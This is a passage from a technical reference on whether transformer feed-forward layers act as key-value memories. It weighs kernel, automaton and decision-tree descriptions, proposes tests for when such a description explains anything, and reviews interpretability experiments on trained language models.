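The formula differs from a kernel machine in ways that matter for his conclusion. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, point out that a kernel machine's weights aᵢ must not depend on the new input x, but in Domingos's formula they do. If the weights could depend on x in any way, every function could be written in this form wherever K(x, x₁) isn't zero, by setting a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) and all other weights to zero. Domingos replies in his talk slides, *Deep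 Networks Are Kernel Machines*, that the coefficients depend on x "only through kernels". This does restrict them, since each aᵢ is an average of −L′ᵢ over training, weighted by the similarity between x and xᵢ at each moment, but the result still isn't a kernel machine in the usual sense. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the dependence hard to interpret and instead identify the network's rate of change at each instant as the exact kernel machine.

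Actual training also takes steps of finite size. Courtois and colleagues give a version of the formula with an error term that grows with the squares of the step sizes and vanishes for linear models. Bell and colleagues found by measurement that ordinary step sizes introduce significant error. Their own exact version is generally a collection of kernel machines, one for each training step. It reduces to a single kernel machine if the untrained network gives the same output for every input and L′ᵢ stays constant during training. For classifiers, they keep L′ᵢ constant by counting the final log-softmax as part of the network. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to the random batches and adaptive optimisers used in practice. Its result concerns the expected output of smooth networks, so it excludes ReLU networks.

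The objection most relevant to memory is that the kernel is learned during training. In most uses of kernel machines, a designer chooses the similarity measure beforehand. The path kernel, by contrast, depends on the weights at every moment, so it changes as the network learns. Guo and colleagues accept the word "memory" for this, but they describe retrieval by a learned similarity, and learning which inputs count as similar is a large part of what people mean by learning a representation.

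Courtois and colleagues tested whether a network that fits the formula can generalize beyond its training examples. The task was to fill in a shape given its outline, which a simple rule solves: move along each line of pixels and switch between outside and inside at every border pixel. A large image network reached almost 100% accuracy on shapes like those it had trained on but failed on very different ones. For single lines of 128 pixels, the researchers designed a network whose structure suited the rule. One of its building blocks computes |u − v| with two ReLU cells, as the two-cell layer does for |x|. With enough channels, the network trained on lines with 10 border pixels had an error of about one in ten million on lines with 20, and the researchers concluded that it had learned the correct algorithm. Small changes to the structure prevented this. Domingos's derivation doesn't distinguish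 the network that found the rule from the one that didn't.

### Several lists for one layer

The digit network of Irie and colleagues makes it possible to compare the lists directly.

| Description | Key | Value | Number of entries | Needed to write it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron by neuron, first hidden layer | Input weights of a neuron | Output weights of the neuron | 800 | The trained weights |
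| Dual form, last matrix | Input to the matrix at a training step | Error signal at that step | 384,000 | The initial weights and a full training record |
| Row by row, last matrix | A row of the matrix | The direction of one output | 10 | The trained weights |

The last two rows of the table describe the same matrix, which turns 800 numbers into ten scores. Both descriptions give the same outputs for every input, but the first treats the matrix as a memory with 384,000 entries and the second as a memory with ten. Model editing assigns keys and values in yet another way, treating the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as the memory and patterns of activation as its keys. In some layers built to store facts, the neurons' weights are random, so a list of neurons isn't a list of facts. The number of memories in a layer therefore depends on how a memory is defined.

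A defender of the dual form can reply that these lists are not on a par. The ten rows are just a way of writing a matrix, while the 384,000 entries are events that took place, and they connect an output to the data behind it. This is a good reason to use the dual form for tracing influence, as the warship example suggests. It is a weaker reason to conclude that the layer works by recalling those events, because the same form exists for every linear layer trained by plain gradient descent, whatever it learned. (Adam, an optimiser in wide use for language models, rescales each weight's change separately, so a step no longer adds a single error signal times a single input.)

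The quarter-turn example shows that the dual form implies little about whether a layer performs lookup. If training alternates between the two examples above for 20 rounds, the dual form has 40 entries but only two distinct keys, (1, 0) and (1, 1). For the input (3, 2), which was not in the training data, each coordinate of the layer's output is then within 0.004 of the correct answer, (−2, 3). Further training brings the matrix arbitrarily close to the exact rotation, which is correct for every point in the plane.

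## When does a description that fits everything still explain something?

Philosophers of mind faced a similar problem with the word "computer". In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. If the proof works, we learn nothing about the brain by saying that it runs a program of this kind, because a rock runs the same program.

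### The rock and the wall

Putnam's programs are finite-state automata, which have a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof with a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in the same physical condition twice, since radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly. So we can label all its conditions during the odd-numbered minutes "A" and the rest "B" without giving any condition both labels. Under these labels the rock goes through ABABABA over the seven minutes, as the automaton does. With other labels it runs a different automaton.

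John Searle made the same point less formally in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association. He said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movement in it had the same structure as the program. He wanted to know how the brain works, and he thought that calling it a computer did not answer this if the stomach and the state of Kansas were computers in the same sense. *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, a post on a philosophy of mind website, reports that almost everyone in the field thinks such a conclusion makes claims about computation trivial.

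Chalmers replies that Putnam's labels cover only what happened to the rock during those seven minutes. An automaton's rule also covers what would have happened in other circumstances, including from states that never came up. If the surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock would have entered a state with no label. A real implementation must therefore support counterfactuals, meaning that whenever the object is in a state labelled A, however it got there, it must go on to a state labelled B.

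Chalmers himself shows that this isn't enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which steps reliably through a sequence, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Their combined readings provide enough reliable sequences to match any automaton that takes no input. Matching an automaton that takes inputs is harder, but an object with a dial and a full record of its past inputs can still match every automaton that would give the same outputs. For example, suppose one machine always outputs 0, and another works out whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and a record of its inputs added, the first machine also runs the prime test by this definition. Chalmers notes that a giant lookup table like the one Ned Block imagined may also count as running any automaton whose outputs it lists.

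Chalmers's remedy is to describe a state as a list of components, require a separate physical region for each, and require the regions to affect one another as the program specifies, for every combination of component states. An object could meet these requirements just by storing records, but each component would have to record all the others. An object with three components would then triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such record-keeping objects still meet his definition, and that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because real computers move data around in memory.

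Searle accepted that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that everything runs every program, but he thought computation would still depend on an observer who treats physical states as symbols. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker result than Putnam's. It argues that, over a limited period, every open physical system goes through the trace of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states from one particular run. Whether a trace is enough for a mind is a hard question, but it isn't enough to explain a neural network, because we can't work out from a list of past outputs what the network will do with the next input.

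### A true description can be uninformative

The key-value description meets Chalmers's standard much better than the rock does. Each hidden neuron is a separate part with its own weights, and the formula gives the right output for every possible input, including inputs the layer never receives. If someone changes a weight, the formula still gives the right output. The dual form of Irie and colleagues also holds for every input, but it would have trouble meeting the demand for separate parts, because its 384,000 entries for the digit network are all added into the same matrix and none has its own location there.

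The description "a feed-forward layer is a key-value memory" is true without contrived labels, but it is too general to explain a particular network. Chalmers points out that every physical system implements an automaton with just one state. This is an objective fact about each system, but we learn nothing about any particular system from it. The key-value formula is more specific, but it still fits every two-layer network. If we fill in a network's actual keys and values, the description fits almost no other network, but then we have only copied out the weights. An explanation has to be more specific than the formula and shorter than the list of weights.

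### Microfeatures and macrofeatures

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind met the same difficulty in December 2023, in the fourth post of its *Fact Finding* series, after failing to work out fully how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team distinguishes microfeatures from macrofeatures. A microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", describes an input so specifically that it is little use for generalising. A macrofeature, such as "has the first name George", describes a general property that many inputs share. A macrofeature helps only if it is relevant to the task, and being named George does little to predict which sport someone plays.

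With a finite set of inputs, we can describe any neuron exactly in terms of microfeatures. If a neuron's activation is 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, it represents "3 times is-LeBron-James plus 1 times is-Aaron-Judge", and so on through the list of athletes. The neuron is then a lookup table, and the layer's output is a sum of such tables. The two-cell layer for |x| looks like this on seven integers:

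| Input | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell with key +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cell with key −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In this description, a neuron is a whole table with one entry per input, while in the key-value description it is a single entry. Both descriptions are exact, and both apply to networks that generalise as well as to networks that memorise. The restriction to finite sets of inputs excludes little in practice. The team's examples are the 70,000 handwritten digits in a standard image collection and the 280,000 images made by cropping each digit in four ways.

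The difference, according to the team, is whether a better description exists. A neuron in an image classifier may be active for pictures with a vertical edge on the left. Its lookup table would be accurate, but "detects a vertical edge on the left" is shorter and also covers pictures that aren't in the table. For the top row of the table above, the better description is "x if x is positive, otherwise 0".

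Some tasks have no such description. The team compares two sets of coloured points in a plane. In one, the colours form a checkerboard, so a network could find which square a point belongs to and give that square's colour. In the other, the colours are random. Nothing about a point except its identity predicts its colour, so a network that gets them all right must have memorised them. The team calls this pure memorisation and argues that the lookup tables are then the only interpretation of the neurons, since the task has no relevant macrofeatures for them to represent. Many real tasks fall in between. Adding "s" forms the plural of most English nouns, but the plurals of words like "child" have to be memorised.

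Part of this argument is true by definition, because the team defines pure memorisation as a task where earlier examples help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is. Features that many athletes share, such as "plays basketball", would help, but the team excludes them on the grounds that the network must look the fact up before it can use them.

If a task has no useful macrofeatures, no network can use any. But a network may not use the macrofeatures a task does have, so we have to inspect the network as well as the task. For example, the sign of a number is an obvious macrofeature for computing its absolute value, but the 201-cell layer described earlier has a separate cell for each integer and no cell for "negative".

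### Measuring an explanation by the work it saves

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure whether one description of a network is better than another. We can always find a network's accuracy on a finite set of inputs by running it on all of them. If we understand how the network works, we should be able to prove a lower bound on its accuracy with much less computation. An explanation is better when the proof is shorter and the bound is closer to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a general test of the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations, however researchers found them.

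Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They found that attention favours larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it, and that the layer then copies whatever it attends to. They used this explanation to write proofs that rely on it to different degrees. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

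| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the separate paths through the network, and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely on the full explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

In the last two proofs, the researchers assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so the guarantee falls as the proof relies more heavily on the explanation. When they compared proofs of the same kind across networks, the guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that the explanation fitted more closely.

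In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) apply the criterion to a feed-forward layer in a network that does modular addition. They count a list of the layer's outputs for all possible inputs as a "null interpretation", which provides no understanding. They aim for a proof that needs an amount of computation proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs. Running every input takes computation proportional to the product of those two numbers.

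By this criterion the key-value formula explains nothing on its own, because computing a layer cell by cell takes exactly the same multiplications as computing it with matrices. But a more specific claim about memory can greatly reduce the work. The one-hot layer for |x| has 40,602 weights, so running it on all 201 integers takes about 8.2 million multiplications. We can instead prove that the layer is a correct lookup table, in which each integer activates only its own cell, by checking that every key has a 1 in the right place and zeros elsewhere and that each value is the correct answer. This takes one step per weight, or about 1/201 of the work. The two-cell layer has a still shorter proof, which doesn't involve memory and covers every real number. For positive x only the first cell is active and the output is x, for negative x only the second is active and the output is −x, and for 0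 both are off.

If a layer stores arbitrary facts, any proof that all its answers are correct must check each fact at least once, because no fact follows from the others. The proof can still take much less computation than running the layer, but the explanation can't be much shorter than the list of facts.

An explanation can be right and still score low, because the score also depends on how well the researchers can bound the leftover error. For one of their simplifications, Gross and colleagues could guarantee 63.3% accuracy with a careful error bound, but only about 0.0003% with a cruder one. They found that small errors in several matrices can look enormous when a proof assumes they combine in the worst possible way, which they don't in the actual network. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. They also say their proofs produced no really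 new insights into how the networks work.

### Networks as decision trees

Like the key-value formula, a decision tree can describe every network. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows that any neural network, with any activation function, is exactly equivalent to a decision tree, which is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question until a leaf gives the output.

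The conversion is easy to see for a ReLU layer. Each neuron tests whether its score is above zero. The results determine which neurons are active, and the output is then a linear formula. The three-cell layer from the start, with the keys (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), tests whether p + q is positive, whether q is positive and whether p is negative for an input (p, q). For (2, 1), the results are yes, yes and no. The formula at that leaf is (p + q, 2q), which gives (3, 2), the same output as before. Three tests allow eight combinations of results, but the tree needs only six leaves because two combinations are impossible. For example, p + q can't be positive if p is negative and q isn't positive.

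The tree explains the two-cell |x| layer well: it checks whether x is above zero and returns x or −x. For large layers, the tree is too big to be a useful explanation. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) gives an algorithm for the exact conversion and notes that the tree grows exponentially with the network. A full tree for one layer of the 2017 translation model, with a test for each of its 2,048 neurons, would have 2²⁰⁴⁸ leaves, a 617-digit number, although many of them would again be unreachable.

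People think decision trees are easy to understand because they picture small ones. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) attributes their clarity to a fairly short sequence of decisions, each based directly on the input data. The paper therefore trains a separate tree to imitate a network's outputs instead of converting the network exactly, even though the tree may perform slightly worse than the network. The approximate tree is more useful as an explanation than an exact conversion because someone can follow it.

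The equivalence also depends on a broad definition of a tree, since the converted tree's questions can combine all the inputs and its leaves contain formulas. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies ordinary trees, which ask about one input number at a time and end in a fixed answer, here 0 or 1. An ordinary tree's output jumps at the boundary between answers, while a ReLU layer's output can only rise steeply, and a steeper rise needs larger weights. For instance, ReLU(cx) − ReLU(cx − 1) rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/c, so a true jump would need an infinite c. Kumar proves that, in any number of dimensions, no one-layer ReLU network with a limited total size of weights can reproduce an ordinary tree's output, even if the network is infinitely wide. Matching only the tree's decisions is easier, and Kumar constructs a smooth score of limited complexity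 that reaches a fixed threshold exactly where the tree would answer 1.

An exact fit to the key-value formula doesn't show that a network recalls answers, even though the word "memory" suggests it. By the same reasoning, Aytekin's result would show that the network applies rules, as "decision tree" suggests, because the same |x| layer fits both descriptions exactly. The tree does show that ReLU networks are linear within each region of inputs, and Aytekin finds that the conversion can save computation in small networks.

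### Five tests for a memory

The description "this layer is a memory" is informative about a particular layer only if it could turn out to be false. The arguments above suggest five tests, which are a working list for this reference, not an established standard.

1. Few cells contribute to the output for any given input.
2. Someone can describe what a cell's key matches and what its value supplies in terms that don't come from the weights, for example "capital of France" and "Paris", and the description holds for new inputs.
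3. Changing one entry changes the outputs that depend on it and leaves the others alone.
4. The layer does no better than guessing on inputs unlike those it has stored.
5. The claim that the layer is a memory makes it possible to predict or bound its outputs with less work than running it.

Three layers from the earlier sections give different results.

| Test | One-hot table for \|x\|, 201 cells | Two-cell layer for \|x\| | Ten-cell approximation of x² |
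|---|---|---|---|
| Few cells contribute | Yes, at most one | At most one, but that is half the layer | Between one and ten |
| Content has a name | Yes: "−7" and "7" | Key only: "positive" or "negative" | Key only: "above 3", for example |
| One entry changes alone | Yes | No, half of all numbers change | Only partly: every input past that cell's bend changes |
| Fails away from stored inputs | Yes, for example at 101 | No | Outside 0 to 10, but not between whole numbers |
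| Memory claim saves work | Yes, about 201-fold | No, the rule for \|x\| does | No, the rule for x² does |

The first two layers fall clearly on opposite sides, although the same formula fits both. Someone could still dispute each test. "Few" has no natural threshold, and rewriting a layer can change how many cells are active without changing its outputs, as with the reversed sigmoid. More seriously, the 2015 memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues would fail this test because its softmax gives every stored sentence some weight. Yet it obviously has a memory, since people put the sentences there. A layer can also spread each stored fact over many cells. A layer that fails the test may therefore still store facts, though probably not as one separate entry per cell.

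The naming test can also pass a neuron that isn't a record of anything, such as one that detects vertical edges, because it is easy to describe. And if Google DeepMind's argument is right, a network that has memorised arbitrary facts may have no cells that anyone can describe in general terms, so the test could reject the purest case of memorisation. The test is fairer if we apply it to both the key and the value, and ask whether the value supplies an answer. The values in the two-cell layer don't supply one.

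Being able to change one part without affecting the others is closer to what people mean by a memory, but other systems allow this too. In the ten-cell approximation of x², changing the last cell's value affects only inputs above 9, although the cell stores no fact about them. A program that applies a rule and keeps a short list of exceptions, as with English plurals, also lets someone change one exception alone. We can sensibly say that part of such a system is a memory.

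Any good explanation can do well on the work-saving test, whatever it's about, so we have to check whether the claim about memory itself saves the work. As with worst-case proofs, a description may fail the test only because nobody has found a good way to bound the errors.

We can check for failure on unfamiliar inputs from the outputs alone, without deciding what counts as a cell. But a network that computes its answers can also fail on such inputs, as the x² layer does well beyond 10, and a soft memory can give a sensible answer between two stored entries by blending them. The test is most informative when a simple rule would give the right answer far from the training examples, because a layer that had learned the rule would succeed there, where a table has no entry.

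## What did experiments on trained language models add to the notation?

Geva and colleagues examined what training puts in the keys and values of a language model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters. The model was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million tokens. Each feed-forward layer has 4,096 memory cells, for a total of 65,536. The model is very small by today's standards, and the study lacked a comparison that later researchers supplied, but most work on the idea still starts from this study.

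### Which texts activate a key

The researchers picked ten keys at random from each layer, 160 in all. They ran the training text through the model one sentence at a time and recorded each key's memory coefficient after every token. The sentence "I love dogs", for example, gives three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each key, they kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients and gave them to a graduate student in language processing, who looked for patterns that at least three of the prefixes shared. The student also classified each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a common topic. Only one person annotated each key, so we don't know how often two annotators would have agreed.

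The annotators found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. For example, the prefixes that activated one first-layer key most strongly all ended in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, patterns based on topic were more common, and one key in layer 16 responded to text about television programmes that had no obvious words in common. The researchers also checked this without annotators, by deleting one token from the strongest prefixes of 1,600 keys. Deleting the last token changed the key's coefficient more than deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers.

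The paper prints all 25 prefixes for one key in layer 5, and they are messier than "a pattern for every key" suggests. Twenty-one of them end in "press", which is a verb in some ("It requires players to press"), means the news media in others, and is a wrestling move in one, so the key seems to match the word's spelling better than its meaning. Of the other four, one ends in "news" and three, including "Leto switched", fit neither of the annotator's two patterns.

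Twenty-five prefixes are also a tiny sample of what activates a key. In this model, a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the cells in a layer, so the average cell should be active for at least a tenth of inputs, or about ten million of the roughly 100 million prefixes in the training text. The label "ends with 'press'" describes the strongest matches and may be wrong about nearly all the weaker ones. A label passes the naming test from the previous section only if it also works on new inputs, but the annotators described inputs already chosen for strongly activating the key.

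### Would an untrained network look the same?

Keys could show patterns that didn't come from training. In the first few layers, the input vector mostly encodes the latest token, so prefixes that end in the same word have similar vectors. Even a key that is just a random direction will match some word's vector best, and prefixes ending in that word can fill the key's top 25. Such a key could easily get the label "ends with 'substitutes'". Measuring how much of the pattern comes from training requires repeating the experiment on a network with random weights, which Geva and colleagues don't report doing.

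Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a comparison of this kind with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate two-layer network that learns to reproduce a model's internal vectors with only a few of its own hidden neurons active at once. Researchers call these neurons features and hope that each one will stand for a single idea. Heap's team trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A large language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts were ones that activated the feature.

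The descriptions often worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. But the test could fail. Scores dropped to roughly chance when the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, so that no word had a stable representation.

Heap and colleagues did find one difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random models features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. They caution that this does not directly measure how abstract a feature is, and they studied autoencoder features rather than keys. Still, their result suggests that the move from single words to topics reported in 2021 is better evidence of learning than the finding that every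 key has some pattern, because random weights did not produce that move.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* includes a random baseline for the memory cells themselves. It also tests transcoders, which are networks that approximately reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using few active neurons. A language model again described each cell or feature from examples, then used the description to predict where that cell or feature would be active in new text. A perfect score for these predictions is 1.

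| What the language model described | Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | Not tested |
| Memory cells, counting only the ten most active per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Memory cells | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Randomly initialised baseline | 0.679 | 0.656 |

This score resembles the naming test for keys, because it uses text that the describer has not seen. The trained cells beat the random baseline by 0.03 in one model and about 0.1 in the other, but the paper's margins of error are around 0.25 for every entry. Training therefore appears to make cells only slightly easier to describe on this measure. The arbitrary lengths of keys and values don't explain the low scores. Rescaling each cell to give its value a length of 1 changed the Gemma score only from 0.710 to 0.706.

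A human judge, one of the paper's authors, was harsher. He or she read the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 randomly chosen cells from the Gemma layer, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the cells. Six of the others matched surface features such as a particular word, and eight matched a broader concept. The counts for autoencoder features were almost the same, at 35, six and nine. The older study found patterns for all 160 of its keys, a much higher share than 14 out of 50, but it used different models, a different type of layer and a different task. Its annotators could list several patterns per key, and each pattern had to appear in only three of 25 prefixes, while the later judge had to decide whether a cell had a clear pattern overall.

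The paper also compared the directions of the cells' values with those of the transcoder's features. Of the layer's 9,216 cells, 527 (5.7%) had a near copy among the features, and 41% had nothing close. In samples of 50, the judge could interpret 23 of the cells with a near copy and nine of those with nothing close. The researchers can't say whether the transcoder split the layer's cells into simpler parts or invented features that the layer doesn't have. The cells and the features were about equally easy to describe, but mostly different.

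### Giving the layer inputs that people can read

Jaiswal and colleagues object to the whole procedure of matching keys with texts. A key in layer 10 never meets a text. It meets a vector that nine earlier layers and an attention step have already changed, and nobody has interpreted that vector. A pattern in the texts might therefore belong to the earlier layers' work rather than to the key. (The deletion experiment has the same weakness, since removing a word also changes everything the earlier layers compute.)

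The models in *MemoryLLM* avoid this problem because their feed-forward layers receive only the current token's starting vector, so every query is a known token. *MemoryLLM* computed the memory coefficients for every token in the vocabulary and grouped tokens with similar coefficients. In the first layer of a one-billion-parameter model, it found groups of punctuation marks, personal names and place names, so similar tokens use similar cells. This result is cleaner than a label for the top 25 prefixes because it covers every input the layer can receive. But similar tokens usually have similar starting vectors, so a random layer would probably show some grouping too.

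Restricting the inputs makes the model worse. With 737 million parameters and the same training, an ordinary model reached a perplexity of 19.7 on web text and the restricted one 22.1 (lower is better). The gap is a rough measure of how much an ordinary layer gains from working on the context. The researchers then moved three-eighths of the feed-forward parameters into a linear component that reads the residual stream, and the billion-parameter version performed almost as well as the ordinary model.

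Jaiswal and colleagues also reduced the output of the feed-forward layers to see which tasks depended on it most. When they halved every layer's output, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 51.6% to 31.7%. Accuracy on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations, fell only from 70.2% to 68.0%. They conclude that the layers matter more for recalling stored information than for reasoning.

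The numbers support this less well than they appear to. Winogrande, one of the reasoning tests, offers two choices, so guessing would score about 50%. The model at full strength scored only 52.3%, which left almost no room for a fall. The largest fall, from 36.1% to 10.9%, was on LAMBADA, which the researchers count as a recall test. But LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, chosen so that people need the wider passage to guess it, so it hardly tests facts stored during training.

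### Which words a value promotes

A language model chooses its next token by taking the dot product of the final vector in the residual stream with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Geva and colleagues applied the same steps to each value in place of the final vector, which ranked all of the roughly 270,000 tokens in the vocabulary. They then compared the value's top token with the token that followed the key's strongest prefix in the training text. If a cell is a record of the form "after this text, expect that word", the two tokens should match.

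In layers 1 to 10, the token a value ranked first almost never matched the one that followed its key's prefix. From layer 11 the match rate climbed to as much as 3.5%, or about 143 of a layer's 4,096 cells. The paper compares this with 0.0004% for a token picked at random, which is a weak baseline because the vocabulary is full of rare words. A value that ranks "the" first would often be right by accident, since "the" makes up roughly one word in twenty of ordinary English. Pairing each value with some other key's prefix would be a fairer comparison.

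Some of the matches are still convincing. One cell in layer 15 gives the highest probability to "part", which is the next word in 92% of its key's 50 strongest prefixes, as in "in large part". That cell would pass the naming test on both sides, and it looks like a stored phrase. Such cells are uncommon. Of the 100 values in the model that gave the highest probability to their top token, 54 had a top token that followed none of the corresponding key's 50 strongest prefixes.

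The near-zero rate in the lower layers is harder to interpret. The output vectors are used at the end of the model, and the researchers suggest that earlier layers may represent information differently. If so, the ranking is meaningless in those layers, and a cell in layer 3 could hold specific information that only layer 4 can use.

Agreement with one next word is also a narrow idea of what a value could do. In 2022 Geva and another group of colleagues published a paper titled *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Promotion, unlike retrieval, is a matter of degree, and the algebra shows how it works. Let r be the final vector and e_w the output vector for the word w. A cell with coefficient h and value v changes the word's score from e_w·r to

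e_w·(r + hv) = e_w·r + h(e_w·v)

Adding a value v with coefficient h multiplies the softmax odds of w against another word u by exp(h(e_w·v − e_u·v)). If a value's dot product is 2 with the output vector for "jail" and 0 with the one for "school", then a coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of "jail" against "school" by about 7.4. The value might also raise the scores of "prison" and "court", with other cells determining which of these words is most likely.

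The same value makes "jail" less likely when its coefficient is negative, which GELU and SwiGLU layers allow. So in most current models, we can't tell from a value's top words alone whether the cell promotes or suppresses them.

### Cells that promote no word

The calculation above leaves out layer normalisation, which most models apply just before scoring the words. This is a common simplification. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses "key weight" and "value weight" as the ordinary names for a neuron's input and output weights, also omits it from its equations. But layer normalisation accounts for most of the effect of certain cells.

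A value can change the model's probabilities even if its dot product with every word's output vector is zero, which means that it promotes no word under the formula. Layer normalisation divides the final vector by the spread of its numbers, and adding a long value can increase that spread. All the scores then shrink by the same factor. If three words have scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Doubling the spread halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0, which changes the probabilities to about 67%, 24% and 9% without changing the ranking.

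*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies cells like this in GPT-2 Small and in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B. Their values lie mostly in directions nearly perpendicular to the output vectors, and they affect the prediction through layer normalisation. They are called entropy neurons, after the measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possible words.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) checked this by disabling three of these cells in GPT-2 Medium. This lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by more than 3% but changed its prediction error by only 0.1%. In a version retrained to run without layer normalisation, disabling the cells changed neither number.

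The value of such a cell adjusts the prediction from the rest of the model. It isn't a prediction on its own, so ranking the vocabulary by it would show nothing of interest.

### How many cells an output needs

Geva and colleagues tested 4,000 prefixes that were not in the training text and found that between 10% and 50% of the cells in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000, were active. Finding the right entry and returning it should take only a few. The share was lowest around layer 10, where cells begin to respond to topics instead of repeated words.

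Training makes layers sparser. *BitSparse* (2026) reports the share of inactive cells in a model with 162 million parameters that uses the square of ReLU. At the start of training about half the cells were inactive, as expected if random dot products are positive as often as negative, so a trained layer with half its cells active is no sparser than an untrained one. The inactive share rose quickly to 82% during training. It was about 93% in Nemotron-H, a trained model with 8 billion parameters and the same activation function.

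Gated layers almost never produce an exact zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) therefore measured what share of coefficients, starting with the smallest, they could set to zero before a model lost more than 1% of its average accuracy on nine tests. For the Gemma 3 models, this share rose with size, from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 74% at 27 billion. The larger model has 21,504 cells per layer, so about 5,600 in each layer still had to stay. Szatkowski and colleagues regard these percentages as a lower limit because they used one simple rule for every layer. The rule ranks cells by coefficient and ignores the lengths of their values, so it may remove some cells that matter and keep others that don't.

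Keeping only the few most active cells loses most of the output. When *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* kept the ten most active cells per token, they accounted for 16% of the variation in the Gemma layer's output and 24% in the Llama layer's. Autoencoders that reconstruct the outputs of the same layers accounted for 70% and 59%. These layers are therefore poor candidates for a memory with one entry per cell, if such a memory should need only a few cells for each output.

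To test whether just one of a layer's many active cells determines its top token, Geva and colleagues compared the top token of the layer's whole output with the top token of each cell's value. In every layer, for at least about 68% of the prefixes, the layer's top token did not match that of any cell.

A layer's top word can be one that none of its cells ranks first. Suppose one cell's value gives "tea" a score of 3, "coffee" 2 and "milk" 0, while another's gives them 0, 2 and 3. If both coefficients are 1, the sums are 3, 4 and 3, so the layer's top word is "coffee".

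This result is the best evidence in the study against the idea that a layer retrieves one stored answer. If it did, its top word would be the top word of the cell that held the answer, whatever the size of that cell's coefficient. The layer could still store an answer in pieces, with several hundred cells each contributing a little. But for most inputs, the result rules out retrieval like that in the film database, where a search returns "Ridley Scott" from a single entry.

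In the remaining cases, at least one cell agreed with the layer. In 60% of these, the next word was a very common one such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the prefix had fewer than five tokens. The researchers suggest that the model may have "cached" very frequent patterns in individual cells, which seems plausible for something like "in large part". But with 4,096 values in a layer, common words are also the most likely to match by accident, and agreement doesn't show that the matching cell produced the output. Testing that would require changing the cell and checking whether the output changed.

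Each feed-forward layer's output is added to a residual stream in which a word may already rank first, so the layer's output alone is not the model's answer. For about a third of predictions, the model's final word already ranked first in the bottom few layers. Later feed-forward layers usually did not change the top word, even when their own output ranked a different one first. When the top word did change, the new one was rarely the layer's own top word. It was more often a word that neither the stream nor the layer had ranked first, like "coffee" in the example. The researchers suggest that a layer sometimes acts as a veto, lowering the top word's score so that another word can replace it.

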